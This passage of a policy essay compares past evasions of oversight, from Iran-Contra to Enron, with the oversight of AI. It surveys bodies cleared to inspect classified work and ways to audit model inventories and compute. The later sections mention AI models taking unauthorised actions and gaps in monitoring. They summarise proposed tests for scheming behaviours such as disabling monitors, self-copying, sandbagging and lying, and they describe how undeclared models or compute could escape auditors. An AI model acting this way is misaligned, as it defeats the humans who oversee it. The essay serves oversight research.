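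The New York Times disclosed the programme in December 2005. Some overseers already knew of it. According to the Department of Justice, congressional leaders of both parties had received more than a dozen briefings, and the NSA's inspector general monitored the work. The disclosure made it possible for Bazan and Elsea (2006) to test the government's claims against the statutes for Congress as a whole, in *Presidential Authority to Conduct Warrantless Electronic Surveillance to Gather Foreign Intelligence Information*.

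In 2008 Congress amended FISA and made part of the surveillance lawful. Under the new Section 702, agencies may intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target, while the court reviews the general rules once a year. The five inspectors general investigated at Congress's request and interviewed more than 200 people, who had mixed views on whether the surveillance had helped. The full report stayed secret for years. DOJ OIG, the Justice Department's inspector general, released a partly declassified version only after The New York Times sued for it.

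The 2008 law restored the court's role by narrowing what the court has to approve. Agencies now collect the communications of nearly 350,000 foreign targets a year, some of whom are in touch with Americans, and officials can search the results for an American's messages without a warrant. Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's top lawyer, defends these searches by arguing that the agencies collected the information lawfully. In April 2026 Congress failed to agree on a warrant requirement and extended the law for 45 days (KIOS, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026). In June the House left for a recess without passing another short extension (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026).

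Checks on compliance have been weakened more than the statute itself, by two steps that required no change to the law. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that President Trump fired all three Democrats on the board that reviews such programmes for their effect on privacy. The FBI also closed the internal office that audited its searches.

### The Pentagon's Strategic Support Branch

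On 23 January 2005, the Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had created an espionage unit, the Strategic Support Branch, that might fall outside two legal requirements to report to Congress. Title 10 required the Pentagon to report deployment orders, and Title 50 required every department to keep Congress informed of its intelligence activities. The story, which the Lawrence Journal-World carried as *Secret espionage unit aids Rumsfeld*, traces the unit to Rumsfeld's written order to end his "near total dependence on CIA" for information from spies. The unit sent small teams of case officers, linguists, interrogators and technicians into the field alongside special operations forces.

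In 1991, Congress had exempted "traditional military activities" and "routine support" for them from the covert-action rules, and the legal argument was about what those words covered. The Pentagon's general counsel had reportedly given "traditional" and "routine" a wider meaning, according to JURIST's *Defense Department denies "bending" statutes by setting up secret espionage arm* (2005). New guidelines also allowed clandestine intelligence gathering to begin before the Pentagon published a deployment order. Under the wider reading, spying in preparation for military operations counted as military activity, and the intelligence committees had no special right to be told about it.

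A Pentagon spokesman denied that any such unit reported directly to Rumsfeld or that the department was trying to bend the law. At a briefing the next day, listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *January 2005 Intelligence News* (2005), officials said the branch was part of the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to VOA, they also said that they had coordinated its creation with the CIA and that its work did not include sabotage or infiltrating hostile groups in disguise. If so, the teams needed no presidential finding. But gathering intelligence is still an intelligence activity even when it needs no finding, so this doesn't settle whether the intelligence committees should have known.

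The two sides also disagreed about what Congress had heard. Two longtime members of the House Intelligence Committee, one from each party, said they knew no details before the Post interviewed them, according to the Deseret News' *Rumsfeld gets vast espionage powers*. Pentagon officials told the Post that they had set up the branch with "reprogrammed" funds and without Congress's explicit approval. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Battles Politics Over New Spy Teams*, two other officials told reporters that members had received a briefing in 2004 and that Congress had approved money for the 2005 budget year. Both accounts could be accurate if the Pentagon started the branch with reprogrammed money and then briefed a few members when it sought a regular budget.

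Of the five cases, this one is the weakest evidence of avoidance, because it rests on newspaper interviews and official denials. Senior lawmakers threatened hearings. Congress has since required prompt notice of some sensitive military operations, but it has settled what counts as a traditional military activity only for cyber operations. Another defence secretary could therefore still make much the same argument about human spies.

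### Data that agencies buy

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to get a phone company's records of where someone's mobile phone has been. Businesses collect similar information from phones, cars and other connected devices, and agencies can buy it from commercial brokers without a warrant.

Lawyers who defend the practice distinguish buying data from compelling its disclosure. The phone company in *Carpenter* had to hand over its records, whereas a broker sells willingly to any customer, and they argue that it would be strange if the government alone could not buy what an advertiser can. But the willing seller is the broker, not the person whose movements are being sold. A panel of advisers to the Director of National Intelligence wrote that few Americans understand how much such data reveals, and fewer still can avoid producing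 it. The panel said information this sensitive was once available, "if at all, only through targeted (and predicated) collection" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2023). Agencies once had to choose a person and have a reason before they could learn such things, but they can now buy data on nearly everyone and decide afterwards whom to examine.

Journalists had reported on particular purchases for several years before the intelligence agencies described the practice themselves. Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, had set up the panel because of the growing volume of data on sale, according to her office (ODNI) in *DNI Haines Statement on Declassified Report on Commercially Available Information* (2023). Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, pressed for disclosure, and the privacy group EPIC filed a Freedom of Information Act request. ODNI released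 a partly declassified version of the panel's report in June 2023.

The agencies could not tell the panel how much data they were buying, what types, or what they did with it (Baumohl, 2023, *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*). They also had no common position on how *Carpenter* applied, according to EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023). Even officials who wanted to cooperate could not have given a congressional committee a complete list of purchases.

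So far, the problem has been addressed only through policy. In May 2024, ODNI (2024) acknowledged that scattered, seemingly harmless data can threaten privacy once agencies combine it and analyze it with better tools. But agencies can still buy data without a warrant, and disclosure has not stopped them. In April 2026, Mother Jones reported that the FBI was buying Americans' phone location data from brokers.

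### Enron's special-purpose entities

Companies must normally include the debts of businesses they control in their own accounts. In the 1990s, American accounting practice made an exception for special-purpose entities, which companies set up for a single transaction or a narrow task. A company could leave such an entity's debts off its balance sheet if outside investors controlled the entity and owned part of it, as the Los Angeles Times (2002) explains. The outsiders' stake could be as small as 3% of the entity's assets. An entity with $100 million of assets might borrow $97 million, and the company that created it could leave all of that debt off its own balance sheet.

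Enron wanted to keep investing in new businesses without damaging its credit rating. In the late 1990s its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, greatly expanded its use of special-purpose entities and ran some of them himself. One partnership, Chewco, turned out not to have enough outside money at risk to qualify for staying off Enron's balance sheet. Other entities were supposed to protect Enron against losses on its investments, but Enron's own shares backed much of that protection, so it was largely insuring itself.

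Enron said in its defence that it had followed the rule with its auditor's approval. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), three directors who investigated for Enron's board, found that some of the accounting was wrong. They also concluded that the partnerships seemed to exist to improve the company's financial statements and had no genuine business purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*. Auditors could have caught the accounting errors by checking every entity against the 3% test, but an entity could pass the test and still mislead investors about who would bear its losses.

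Enron's collapse began in October 2001, when the company announced large losses and newspapers reported on Fastow's partnerships. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, then opened an inquiry. Enron went bankrupt that December.

In 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes American accounting rules, required a company to include an entity in its accounts if the company bore most of the entity's expected losses or stood to receive most of its gains, whether or not it legally owned the entity. This rule was harder to get round, but banks still did. Some sold an outside investor a thin slice of risk, calculated to absorb most of the expected losses on paper, and kept the rest. When markets froze in 2007, Citigroup and others took tens of billions of dollars of assets back onto their balance sheets. In 2009 the board rewrote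 the rule again. A company must now include an entity if the company has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the entity's performance and also stands to bear significant losses or receive significant benefits.

### Definitions, secrecy and private parties

| Case | Disputed definition | Role of secrecy | Role of private parties | What first made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
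| Iran-Contra | Whether NSC staff were "involved in intelligence activities" | Essential | Essential, as operators and donors | A downed plane and a magazine report |
| Warrantless surveillance | Whether authorising force also authorised surveillance | Essential | Phone companies helped | A newspaper |
| Strategic Support Branch | What counts as a "traditional military activity" | Disputed | None known | A newspaper |
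| Data purchases | Whether buying data needs a warrant | Helpful but not essential | Essential, as sellers | News reports, then a senator and an information request |
| Enron | When an entity is really someone else's | Helped by obscure disclosures | Essential, as nominal owners | The company's losses and newspapers |

Every route relied on a disputed definition, though to different degrees. The legal argument matters most for data purchases, because it is strong enough for the practice to continue in public. It mattered far less in the Iran-Contra affair, since hardly anyone outside the operation heard the argument until it had failed. An organisation's willingness to publish its legal reasoning is therefore a useful test of its motives. An organisation that would publish may still be wrong about the law, but it is probably not relying on secrecy.

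In each case, work or risk moved from an organisation that the overseer's powers covered to a private party that they did not cover in the same way. The Enterprise could spend money that Congress had not appropriated. Data brokers can sell agencies information that the agencies would otherwise need a judge's permission to demand. Enron's outside investors supplied the signatures and small stakes that an accounting test required.

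No overseer using routine powers was the first to reveal any of the five cases to the public. The data purchases come closest. A member of an oversight committee pressed for the facts and the director had commissioned the study herself, but journalists had already reported on the practice. In the Iran-Contra affair, the committees asked the right questions, but officials lied to them. In the surveillance case, a few legislators knew, but secrecy rules meant they could do little with the knowledge. Overseers did much better once a scandal had broken. They then knew what to ask for and obtained testimony, bank records and internal memoranda that journalists could not have got.

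These cases are a selected sample, so they don't show that routine oversight never works. An improper operation that an inspector general quietly stops in its first week doesn't become a famous scandal, and successful concealment stays unknown. The known cases are those that grew large, involved many participants or went badly wrong, and nobody can say what share of all such moves they represent. Nuclear inspectors likewise struggle to estimate how many undeclared sites they have missed.

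### Where the comparison with AI fails

In most of these cases, someone moved an activity away from a rule that was already in force. Much internal and classified use of AI has no such rule, or one that is only months old, so a developer that keeps a model to itself may not be avoiding anything. The comparison will fit better as the state laws take effect, and Enron is probably the closest precedent for them. Like the 3% test, these laws' numerical thresholds give companies a reason to structure themselves to fall just outside the rules' scope. California makes this harder to do by splitting a company, because it counts affiliates' revenue.

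Secret operations in the past also needed many people. North depended on pilots, donors, foreign governments and a secretary who helped him destroy documents. The surveillance programme needed lawyers, and some of them eventually refused to approve it. An AI system can do work that once required dozens of staff, so there may be fewer people who could object or talk. It may also never leave a data centre, which rules out the kind of accident that exposed the contra supply flights. But software can easily record everything a model does. Investigators of an AI deployment could therefore have complete logs, provided that someone had switched on logging and nobody had deleted the files, while the Iran-Contra investigators had to rely on a memorandum that had not been shredded.

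The cases also differ in intent, because North knew what he was hiding, while in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered only afterwards what their own models had done on other organisations' computers. A law that punishes deliberate concealment does little about conduct that the responsible company has not noticed. The data purchases are a better guide to this problem, since the agencies had lost track of what they were buying without trying to hide it.

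The rules were also slow to change. Congress took about five years to rewrite the covert-action rules after the contra supply flights became public, and two and a half years to amend FISA after the newspaper disclosure. The accounting board acted within about 14 months of Enron's bankruptcy, but took another six years to issue a rule that dealt with the banks. A developer can replace its best model several times in two years, so a rule written in response to one model's misuse would probably become law after the developer's staff had stopped using that model.

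## Oversight bodies cleared to see classified work

In the United States, officials who may lawfully examine secret programmes they don't work for include agency inspectors general, auditors from the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and members of several congressional committees. Congress created none of these bodies to inspect AI models, but they could start doing so on classified networks sooner than any new institution could. The closest precedent for a specialist inspector is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small agency that has worked inside the country's nuclear weapons plants since 1989.

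### What an inspector of secret work needs

Suppose an inspector hears that a military intelligence unit uses a language model to summarise intercepted messages, and that the model sometimes invents details. To investigate, she needs a security clearance and a briefing into the programme that holds the messages. These permit her to see secrets but don't oblige the unit to show them to her, so she also needs a legal right of access to the unit's logs, test results and a working copy of the model. Ideally the law lets her, rather than the unit, decide what is relevant.

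She needs technical staff who can run the model on old messages and count its errors. Without them, she will depend on the unit's own description of how well the model works. She also needs to be independent of the unit's commander, who must not be able to choose her, cut her budget or end her career.

Once the inspector has finished, something has to reach the public, even if it is only the number of systems she inspected and the number of requests the unit refused. She also needs at least the power to make the commander answer her findings in writing by a set date. With more power, she could order the unit to stop using the model.

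These six tests depend on one another. An office needs engineers to understand the model logs it has the legal right to collect, and even skilled testers see only what the agency or developer agrees to show them if they have no legal right to see more.

| Body | Clearance | Right of access | Technical staff | Independence | Public output | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency inspectors general | Yes | Broad, but some agency heads can block sensitive audits | Mostly auditors and investigators | Separate from the units they inspect, but the president can dismiss them | Reports, often redacted | Subpoenas for contractors' documents; recommendations to the agency |
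| GAO | Yes, for the staff who need it | Broad, but weaker for intelligence | Some specialists | Strong, because it works for Congress | Most of its reports | Lawsuits for some records; recommendations |
| Intelligence and armed services committees | Members by virtue of office; staff need clearances | Broad | Few | Strong on paper, weaker when the president's party controls the committee | Occasional reports and hearings | Subpoenas, budgets and new laws |
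| US government AI testers | Mainly unclassified testing | None; developers agree to tests | Yes, but a small office | Weak | Stopped in 2026 | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Some staff | None; developers agree to tests | Strong | Independent of developers, but part of a ministry | Selected results | None |

### Inspectors general, the GAO and Congress

Inspectors general audit and investigate their own agencies. The Inspector General Act of 1978 entitles most of them to their agency's records and lets them subpoena documents from contractors, which matters when a contractor stores a model's logs. The defence secretary can stop an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general if it involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but must then explain the decision to Congress.

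Inspectors general already have security-cleared staff close to classified work, so they are probably the best placed of the existing bodies to find out how a unit uses a model. But they lack job security. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. An inspector general who fears dismissal might avoid auditing an AI programme the president favours, and outsiders would not know.

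The GAO is safer from this kind of pressure because it works for Congress. It can sue an agency for records, though not for records of activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence. It also has some experience with AI, having reviewed 13 AI purchases in depth at four agencies, including the Pentagon. But its auditors often have to start from an agency's own lists, and the GAO found that the Pentagon's inventory of its AI activities left out the classified ones.

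The GAO also cannot make an agency follow its advice. For example, it recommended that the Pentagon set a timeline for working out who belongs to its AI workforce. The department partly agreed and sent a plan in August 2024. In September 2025, the GAO still listed the recommendation as open and had received no further update.

Congressional committees have the strongest means of getting answers, because they can issue subpoenas and cut budgets, but they mostly lack staff who could test a model. They can also end up using computers provided by the agency they are investigating. Senate staff examining the CIA's interrogation programme did so, and in 2014 the CIA's inspector general confirmed that agency employees had improperly searched those computers. Anyone who inspects a model's logs on an agency's network runs the same risk, so an inspection body needs its own secure computers and the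 right to copy logs onto them.

### The GAO's study of responsible AI at the Pentagon

A GAO study published on 14 October 2026 illustrates that cleared auditors can tell the public a lot but have little power to change things. The GAO examined how far the Pentagon had put into practice the six "tenets" of responsible AI it adopted in a 2021 memo. The tenets call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring, among other things.

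Military Times reports that the division responsible had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's implementation plan were incomplete. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials said other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had taken precedence. The council has since resumed meeting, but it had no charter setting out its duties or how often it must meet, and the GAO warned that it could lapse again.

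The GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of which identify targets or process surveillance. According to NPR's account, carried by KJZZ as *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in the field. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

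Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to give a reliable rate for the whole department. Some of the ten were at an early stage, and most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But officials have little reason to exaggerate their own shortcomings, so the unfavourable answers are fairly credible. The three uncertain answers about monitoring are the most worrying for oversight, because an inspector who arrives a year later will have little evidence to examine if nobody has monitored the system or kept its logs.

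Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, not a binding department instruction. An auditor can therefore report that a project ignores them, but not that it has broken a rule. The Pentagon accepted both of the GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, though eight days is too short to prove bad faith. Officials had told the GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation, which is a better indication of the department's intentions. The GAO has also asked Congress to order the department to carry out some of its earlier recommendations on AI, which suggests that its advice alone is not enough.

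### Government AI testers and a confidential framework

Government AI testers have the technical skills that the auditors lack. The US testing body began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It kept its main task of testing models under voluntary agreements with developers, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that the Commerce Department put it in charge of unclassified evaluations of national security risks and told it to work with the defence and intelligence agencies. CAISI therefore has no obvious right to examine what those agencies do with a model on their own networks.

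The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* describes an office with $10 million a year and no permanent director, which has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP anonymously that the White House had recently had the centre's staff report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen, but more influence wouldn't help outside readers, who can no longer see its research.

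Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the American centre's budget and does publish some of its findings, including its August report on Mythos 5's unauthorised actions. Like the American centre, it depends on developers' consent. It belongs to a government ministry, and no law entitles it to inspect how the armed forces or intelligence agencies use AI. Both bodies can learn a lot about a model before officials start using it, but unless those officials cooperate, they can learn almost nothing afterwards.

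The White House has meanwhile set up its own testing process. President Trump's order of June 2026 asks major developers to submit new models to the government 30 days before public release, and it gave officials 60 days to finish a framework for reviewing them. That deadline passed on 1 August without an announcement, and a few days later officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta to settle the details, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. The review would cover only "closed" models, which developers don't release for download.

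CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that officials finalised the framework that month but did not publish it. Lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach, according to Tucker (2026) in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*. A coalition of groups from left and right asked officials to publish the framework, and open-source developers had largely missed the preview that the big companies received, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

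In Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a columnist defends the secrecy. He argues that the process exists mainly to give the government an early look at what is coming, so it makes sense to hide what officials learn about new ways of attacking computers. That is a good reason to withhold test results and the hardest test questions, but a much weaker one for concealing who does the testing, which models they must see and what happens when a model does badly. The columnist acknowledges that governments don't use secret tests to judge the safety of cars or medicines.

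The framework would also do little about the uses that are hardest to see. Its 30-day period is counted back from a public release, so it never applies to a model that stays inside the company.

### The nuclear weapons plants

For more than four decades, the US government let the department that made nuclear weapons judge the safety of its own plants. By the 1980s this was the Department of Energy (DOE), which set the production targets, wrote the safety rules and supervised the private contractors who ran the sites. The weapons plants mostly had no separate regulator like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversaw commercial reactors, and secrecy kept other outsiders away.

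Serious failures came to light during that decade. In 1984, people living near a uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, learned that it had been releasing uranium dust. After the Chernobyl disaster, reviewers examined the weapons reactors more closely, and in January 1987 the DOE shut down the N Reactor at Hanford, Washington, for safety work and never returned it to production. The reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina, stopped in 1988, after operators mishandled an attempt to restart one of them. That autumn, congressional committees released an internal memorandum that listed 30 serious reactor incidents at the site since 1957, which the public had not known about.

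In September 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), with five members and a technical staff. It is in the executive branch but outside the DOE. In 2020 it had around 100 staff and a budget of roughly $30 million (Leone 2020, *After Turf Wars, DNFSB, DOE Working on Info-Sharing Accord*). That budget is three times what CAISSI gets to test the whole frontier AI industry.

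The Board does well on most of the six tests. Its inspectors hold clearances, and some are based permanently at the plants. The Atomic Energy Act requires the energy secretary to give it "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, staff and information the Board considers necessary. The secretary may deny access only to people who lack the right clearance or don't need the access for their work. The Board publishes its safety recommendations, and the secretary must publicly accept or reject them.

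The Board is much weaker at making the DOE act. It can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but it can't fine anyone, close a plant or order a repair. In 2019 it recommended safety improvements at Savannah River's tritium facilities, which the DOE rejected. The Board then asked for yearly progress reports, which was about all it could do, and the report due in April 2026 did not arrive.

Advice can still be useful without enforcement. Workers at the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, raised doubts about quality checks on safety components. The Board investigated and identified 19 possible improvements, which outsiders without clearances could not have done. The DOE's reply was due on 15 April 2026, but the Board was still waiting for it in July.

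### How the DOE restricted the board's access

For about three decades, the Department of Energy (DOE) usually gave the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board what it asked for. In 2018 the DOE changed the terms with Order 140.1, which did not apply to facilities that the DOE placed in its lower hazard categories. The order also defined "public health and safety" as the safety of people outside the site boundary, which left out the workers inside. The Board objected that year, writing that the law lets the Board, not the DOE, decide what the Board's oversight requires.

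The GAO largely agreed with the Board. Its *Nuclear Safety* (2020) found that the order restricted access to information in ways that the statute did not. Congress narrowed the energy secretary's power to refuse access, according to the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons. The DOE replaced the order in June 2020, HSToday notes. Congress then told the two agencies to put their relationship in writing, and in February 2022 they signed a memorandum committing the DOE to "fully cooperate", ExchangeMonitor reported. DOE's *Supplementary Agreement for MOU* (2022) gives resident inspectors the same access as site employees. Four years later, Sam Altman promised something similar to OpenAI's outside evaluators, though no statute required it.

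The settlement lasted about three years. In July 2025 DNFSB (2025) told Congress that the DOE had denied it nothing in the previous six months. In October, after the Board's chairman left, DNFSB (2025) reminded the energy secretary that he was still required to give it full access. By then its staff's requests were starting to go unanswered. On 10 March 2026 senior DOE officials sent field offices a memo asserting that the secretary could refuse access to anything he considered outside the Board's jurisdiction.

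In a letter that April, DNFSB (2026) listed 12 staff requests that the DOE had not fulfilled. Officials had removed the Board's staff from a regular safety call they had long attended. At the Nevada site, where scientists experiment with nuclear materials, officials cut off the Board's access to databases without telling it. They later supplied some reports but blacked out everything they classed as outside the Board's remit.

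In July, DNFSB (2026) reported being explicitly denied access eight times in six months and called its access problems the most significant in its history. One denial concerned technical reviews the DOE had used to justify permanently exempting two Pantex projects from basic nuclear safety requirements. Officials said the reviews were "intended strictly for internal purposes". The Board also had to abandon a review of electrical testers at Pantex, which matter because a stray current can be dangerous inside a nuclear explosive.

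The main problem with the DOE's position is that the statute lets the Board decide what is relevant, and the DOE takes over that decision when it blacks out whatever it judges irrelevant. The DOE does have some reason to withhold material, since the Nevada site does work unrelated to the Board's mission and officials may write less frankly in a draft if they expect an outside agency to read it. But the Board's staff have clearances, and they want to see drafts because a safety rule is easier to correct before anyone adopts it.

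The Board was also losing members. By August only one of its five seats was filled, so it lacked the quorum to make formal recommendations, according to the campaign site nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), which blames recent administrations of both parties. Some DOE officials cited the missing quorum as a reason not to answer, though the Board says its right to information doesn't depend on one. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the Board still could not get full access to the Nevada site in late November.

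An inspector for AI can expect to face all of these tactics. An agency could say that a model's logs also cover matters outside the inspector's remit, or that a bad test result is only a draft. A government could leave the inspector's post empty. The protection that has held up best is a modest requirement that the Board tell Congress twice a year which requests the DOE has refused. This reporting hasn't restored the Board's access, but it lets the public count the refusals.

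An AI inspector would also need a way to get new evidence, because an agency may never have tested its model for the fault she suspects. The Board's ordinary requests for information cover only existing documents, according to DOE's *Desk Reference*. The Board can also require the DOE to write a new report, as it did for the tritium facilities, but the DOE missed several reporting deadlines in 2026. If the inspector had the right to run the test herself, she would depend less on the agency's cooperation.

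### Norway and the Netherlands

Some European overseers can search the intelligence services' computer systems without having to ask for documents. One is Norway's EOS Committee, which has overseen the country's secret services since 1996. Parliament elects its seven members, who aren't sitting members of parliament and have a professional staff. Committee inspectors visit the services and search their electronic records, so they can find files that officials don't mention.

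The committee oversees intelligence, surveillance and security work that public authorities carry out, control or commission, whichever organisation does the work. A surveillance model should therefore remain under its oversight if it moves from one Norwegian agency to another or to a contractor. The committee normally reviews work after the event but can demand information about current cases, which British, French and Australian legislators generally can't. It has less access to the foreign intelligence service's most sensitive material, such as the identities of sources. It publishes an annual report but can't give the services orders.

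The Dutch review committee (CTIVD) also has direct access to the systems of the civilian and military intelligence services. It publishes reports and puts secret details in classified annexes. It has binding powers in some areas. In 2022 it upheld a complaint from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and ordered the services to delete five large collections of data they had kept too long. Since July 2024, a temporary law has also let the CTIVD order the services to stop unlawful activity during an operation when they are investigating countries with offensive cyber programmes. The services can appeal to the country's highest administrative court.

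That power would be useful when an AI agent works inside a foreign network for months, because an overseer could intervene before it finished. But an overseer who stopped an operation by mistake could make the service lose its access to a target, which is why the right of appeal matters. Both countries have small intelligence services compared with America's, and a few inspectors searching by hand could not cover the Pentagon. But with direct access, software could do part of the searching, for example by flagging every use of a model that the agency had not declared.

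### Giving an inspector something to check

Even with full access, an inspector needs a standard to compare a model against. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) proposes one. The Pentagon already requires AI systems to be "reliable" and "governable", meaning that they do what they should and that people can switch them off. The paper proposes that agencies turn these requirements into tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals.

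The tests would check whether a model disables its monitoring, copies itself elsewhere, underperforms on purpose, sabotages a task, games its evaluation, gains access to forbidden tools, lies about what it has done or secretly reports its users to outsiders. In government, secret reporting could expose classified material, because a model that its developer has trained to object to wrongdoing could send that material to a newspaper or to the developer's uncleared staff. Separate "control" tests would check whether the agency's safeguards could stop a model that tried any of these behaviours.

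Agencies would first test the model in a controlled environment, then in realistic trials with unclassified data and few permissions. They would raise the stakes gradually and send the model back for closer study if it misbehaved. Before testing, they would write down which results they would accept. Pistillo and Stix admit that no test can prove a model reliable, and they compare the process to a background check, which looks for reasons to distrust someone.

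The paper's most practical proposal is to put the tests into contracts. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with AI developers were for prototypes, and the law leaves the terms of such agreements open to negotiation. The Pentagon could therefore refuse, without waiting for Congress, to move from a prototype to full production until the model had passed the tests.

The agency would be judging its own work, and officials in a hurry could set a low standard, or test one version and deploy the next. But they would have to write the standard down first, so an inspector general or GAO auditor could later compare it with the results. At present, such an auditor may find only a general tenet about reliability and an official who believes the project meets it.

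An auditor would also need to know which version of the model produced the results. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) suggests a "Model and System Dossier" for AI that agencies use in their decisions, recording each system's purpose, evaluations, monitoring and versions. Caputo would also require new procedures when an update materially changes a system. He is writing about ordinary administration, but a classified version of the dossier would save an inspector weeks of work.

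Caputo also describes *Trump v. Slaughter*, the 29 June 2026 ruling in which the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. A new AI board modelled on the DNFSB would therefore have less independence than Congress could once have given it. This favours an inspection unit inside the GAO, with engineers on loan from CAISSI or the national laboratories. Congress would first have to change the law that stops the GAO from suing for foreign intelligence records, because many of the models that most need inspecting handle that material.

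## Checking that a list of deployments is complete

An auditor can check every deployment on a company's list and still miss any that the company left off. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their "most capable internal model(s)" for a review of the risks from AI agents inside the companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company decided which of its models met that description, so the review could have missed a weaker model running with fewer safeguards. Any company could also have withdrawn without the public finding out.

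Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider the same problem for treaties between rival states. They ask whether a party describes its declared work truthfully, whether that work follows the rules, whether its known data centres also do undeclared work, and whether it has secret data centres. A party with something to hide will use the route inspectors watch least, so the chance of catching it is roughly the chance that the weakest check would catch it. An audit of only declared models would miss undeclared work and secret sites.

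### An inventory of models and their copies

A useful inventory records every trained model, saved checkpoint and copy, along with its location, who can run it and which earlier model it came from. Brundage and colleagues call it "portfolio blindness" when an audit examines a company's best-behaved system and treats it as typical. They note that the developer may also have preview versions for partners, versions tuned for one customer, and model weights sent to a data centre that a customer controls. A classified deployment may consist of weights sent in this way, and the developer may not know how many more copies the customer has made.

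An auditor can search for copies of a model by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Identical files have identical hashes, but changing a single weight produces a different hash, so a lightly retrained copy looks like an unrelated file. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors develop statistical signatures of models to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use.

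Codenames can also make a list harder to check. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic covers three recent unreleased models and one from 2022, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR understood that the codenames Anthropic gave it for the models differed from the ones the company uses internally. An auditor would need the internal names to find those models in Anthropic's computing logs.

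The best test of an inventory is to compare it with records that the company keeps for other reasons. A server must load a model's weights before running it, so a log of loaded files should match the inventory. Such a comparison could have revealed the checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked when it shut down its research model in July 2026.

None of this needs new technology, but companies may not know their own totals. According to The Insider's *Исследователи нашли в системе мониторинга OpenAI уязвимость*, a Russian article relaying Reuters, OpenAI had claimed to monitor nearly all its internal traffic, but METR later estimated that monitoring covered only 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic on the company's stronger models. OpenAI and METR may have counted different traffic, but such a wide range from evaluators with inside access suggests that the total was hard to establish.

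### Reconciling computing time

Every deployment uses computing time, so an auditor can look for one missing from the list by comparing the computing time available to the company with the time it can explain. Researchers call this compute accounting.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, installed for a full year. At 8,760 hours each, that gives 876 million accelerator-hours. The developer declares jobs that used 840 million, which leaves 36 million. It reports that the chips were idle 3% of the time, which explains 26.3 million of those hours and leaves about 9.7 million unexplained.

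To see what someone could do with those hours, assume that each accelerator can perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice:

9.7 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 operations

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4. The unexplained hours would be enough for about 70% of such a training run, or for running an undeclared model on about 1,100 accelerators all year.

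The result depends heavily on the figure for idle time.

| True idle time | Hours left unexplained | Operations at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27.2 million | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| 2% | 18.5 million | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 3% | 9.7 million | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 4% | 1.0 million | 0.1 × 10^25 |
| 5% | None; the hours add up to more than the year's capacity | None |

Each percentage point of idle time equals 8.8 million hours, nearly the whole gap. If the chips were idle 1% of the time and the company reported 4%, it could hide almost enough computing to train two GPT-4s. If the auditor assumed 3%, an honest company whose chips were idle 4.1% of the time would seem to be missing 9.7 million hours. The auditor therefore has to measure idle time herself, for instance with electricity meters on the supply to each server.

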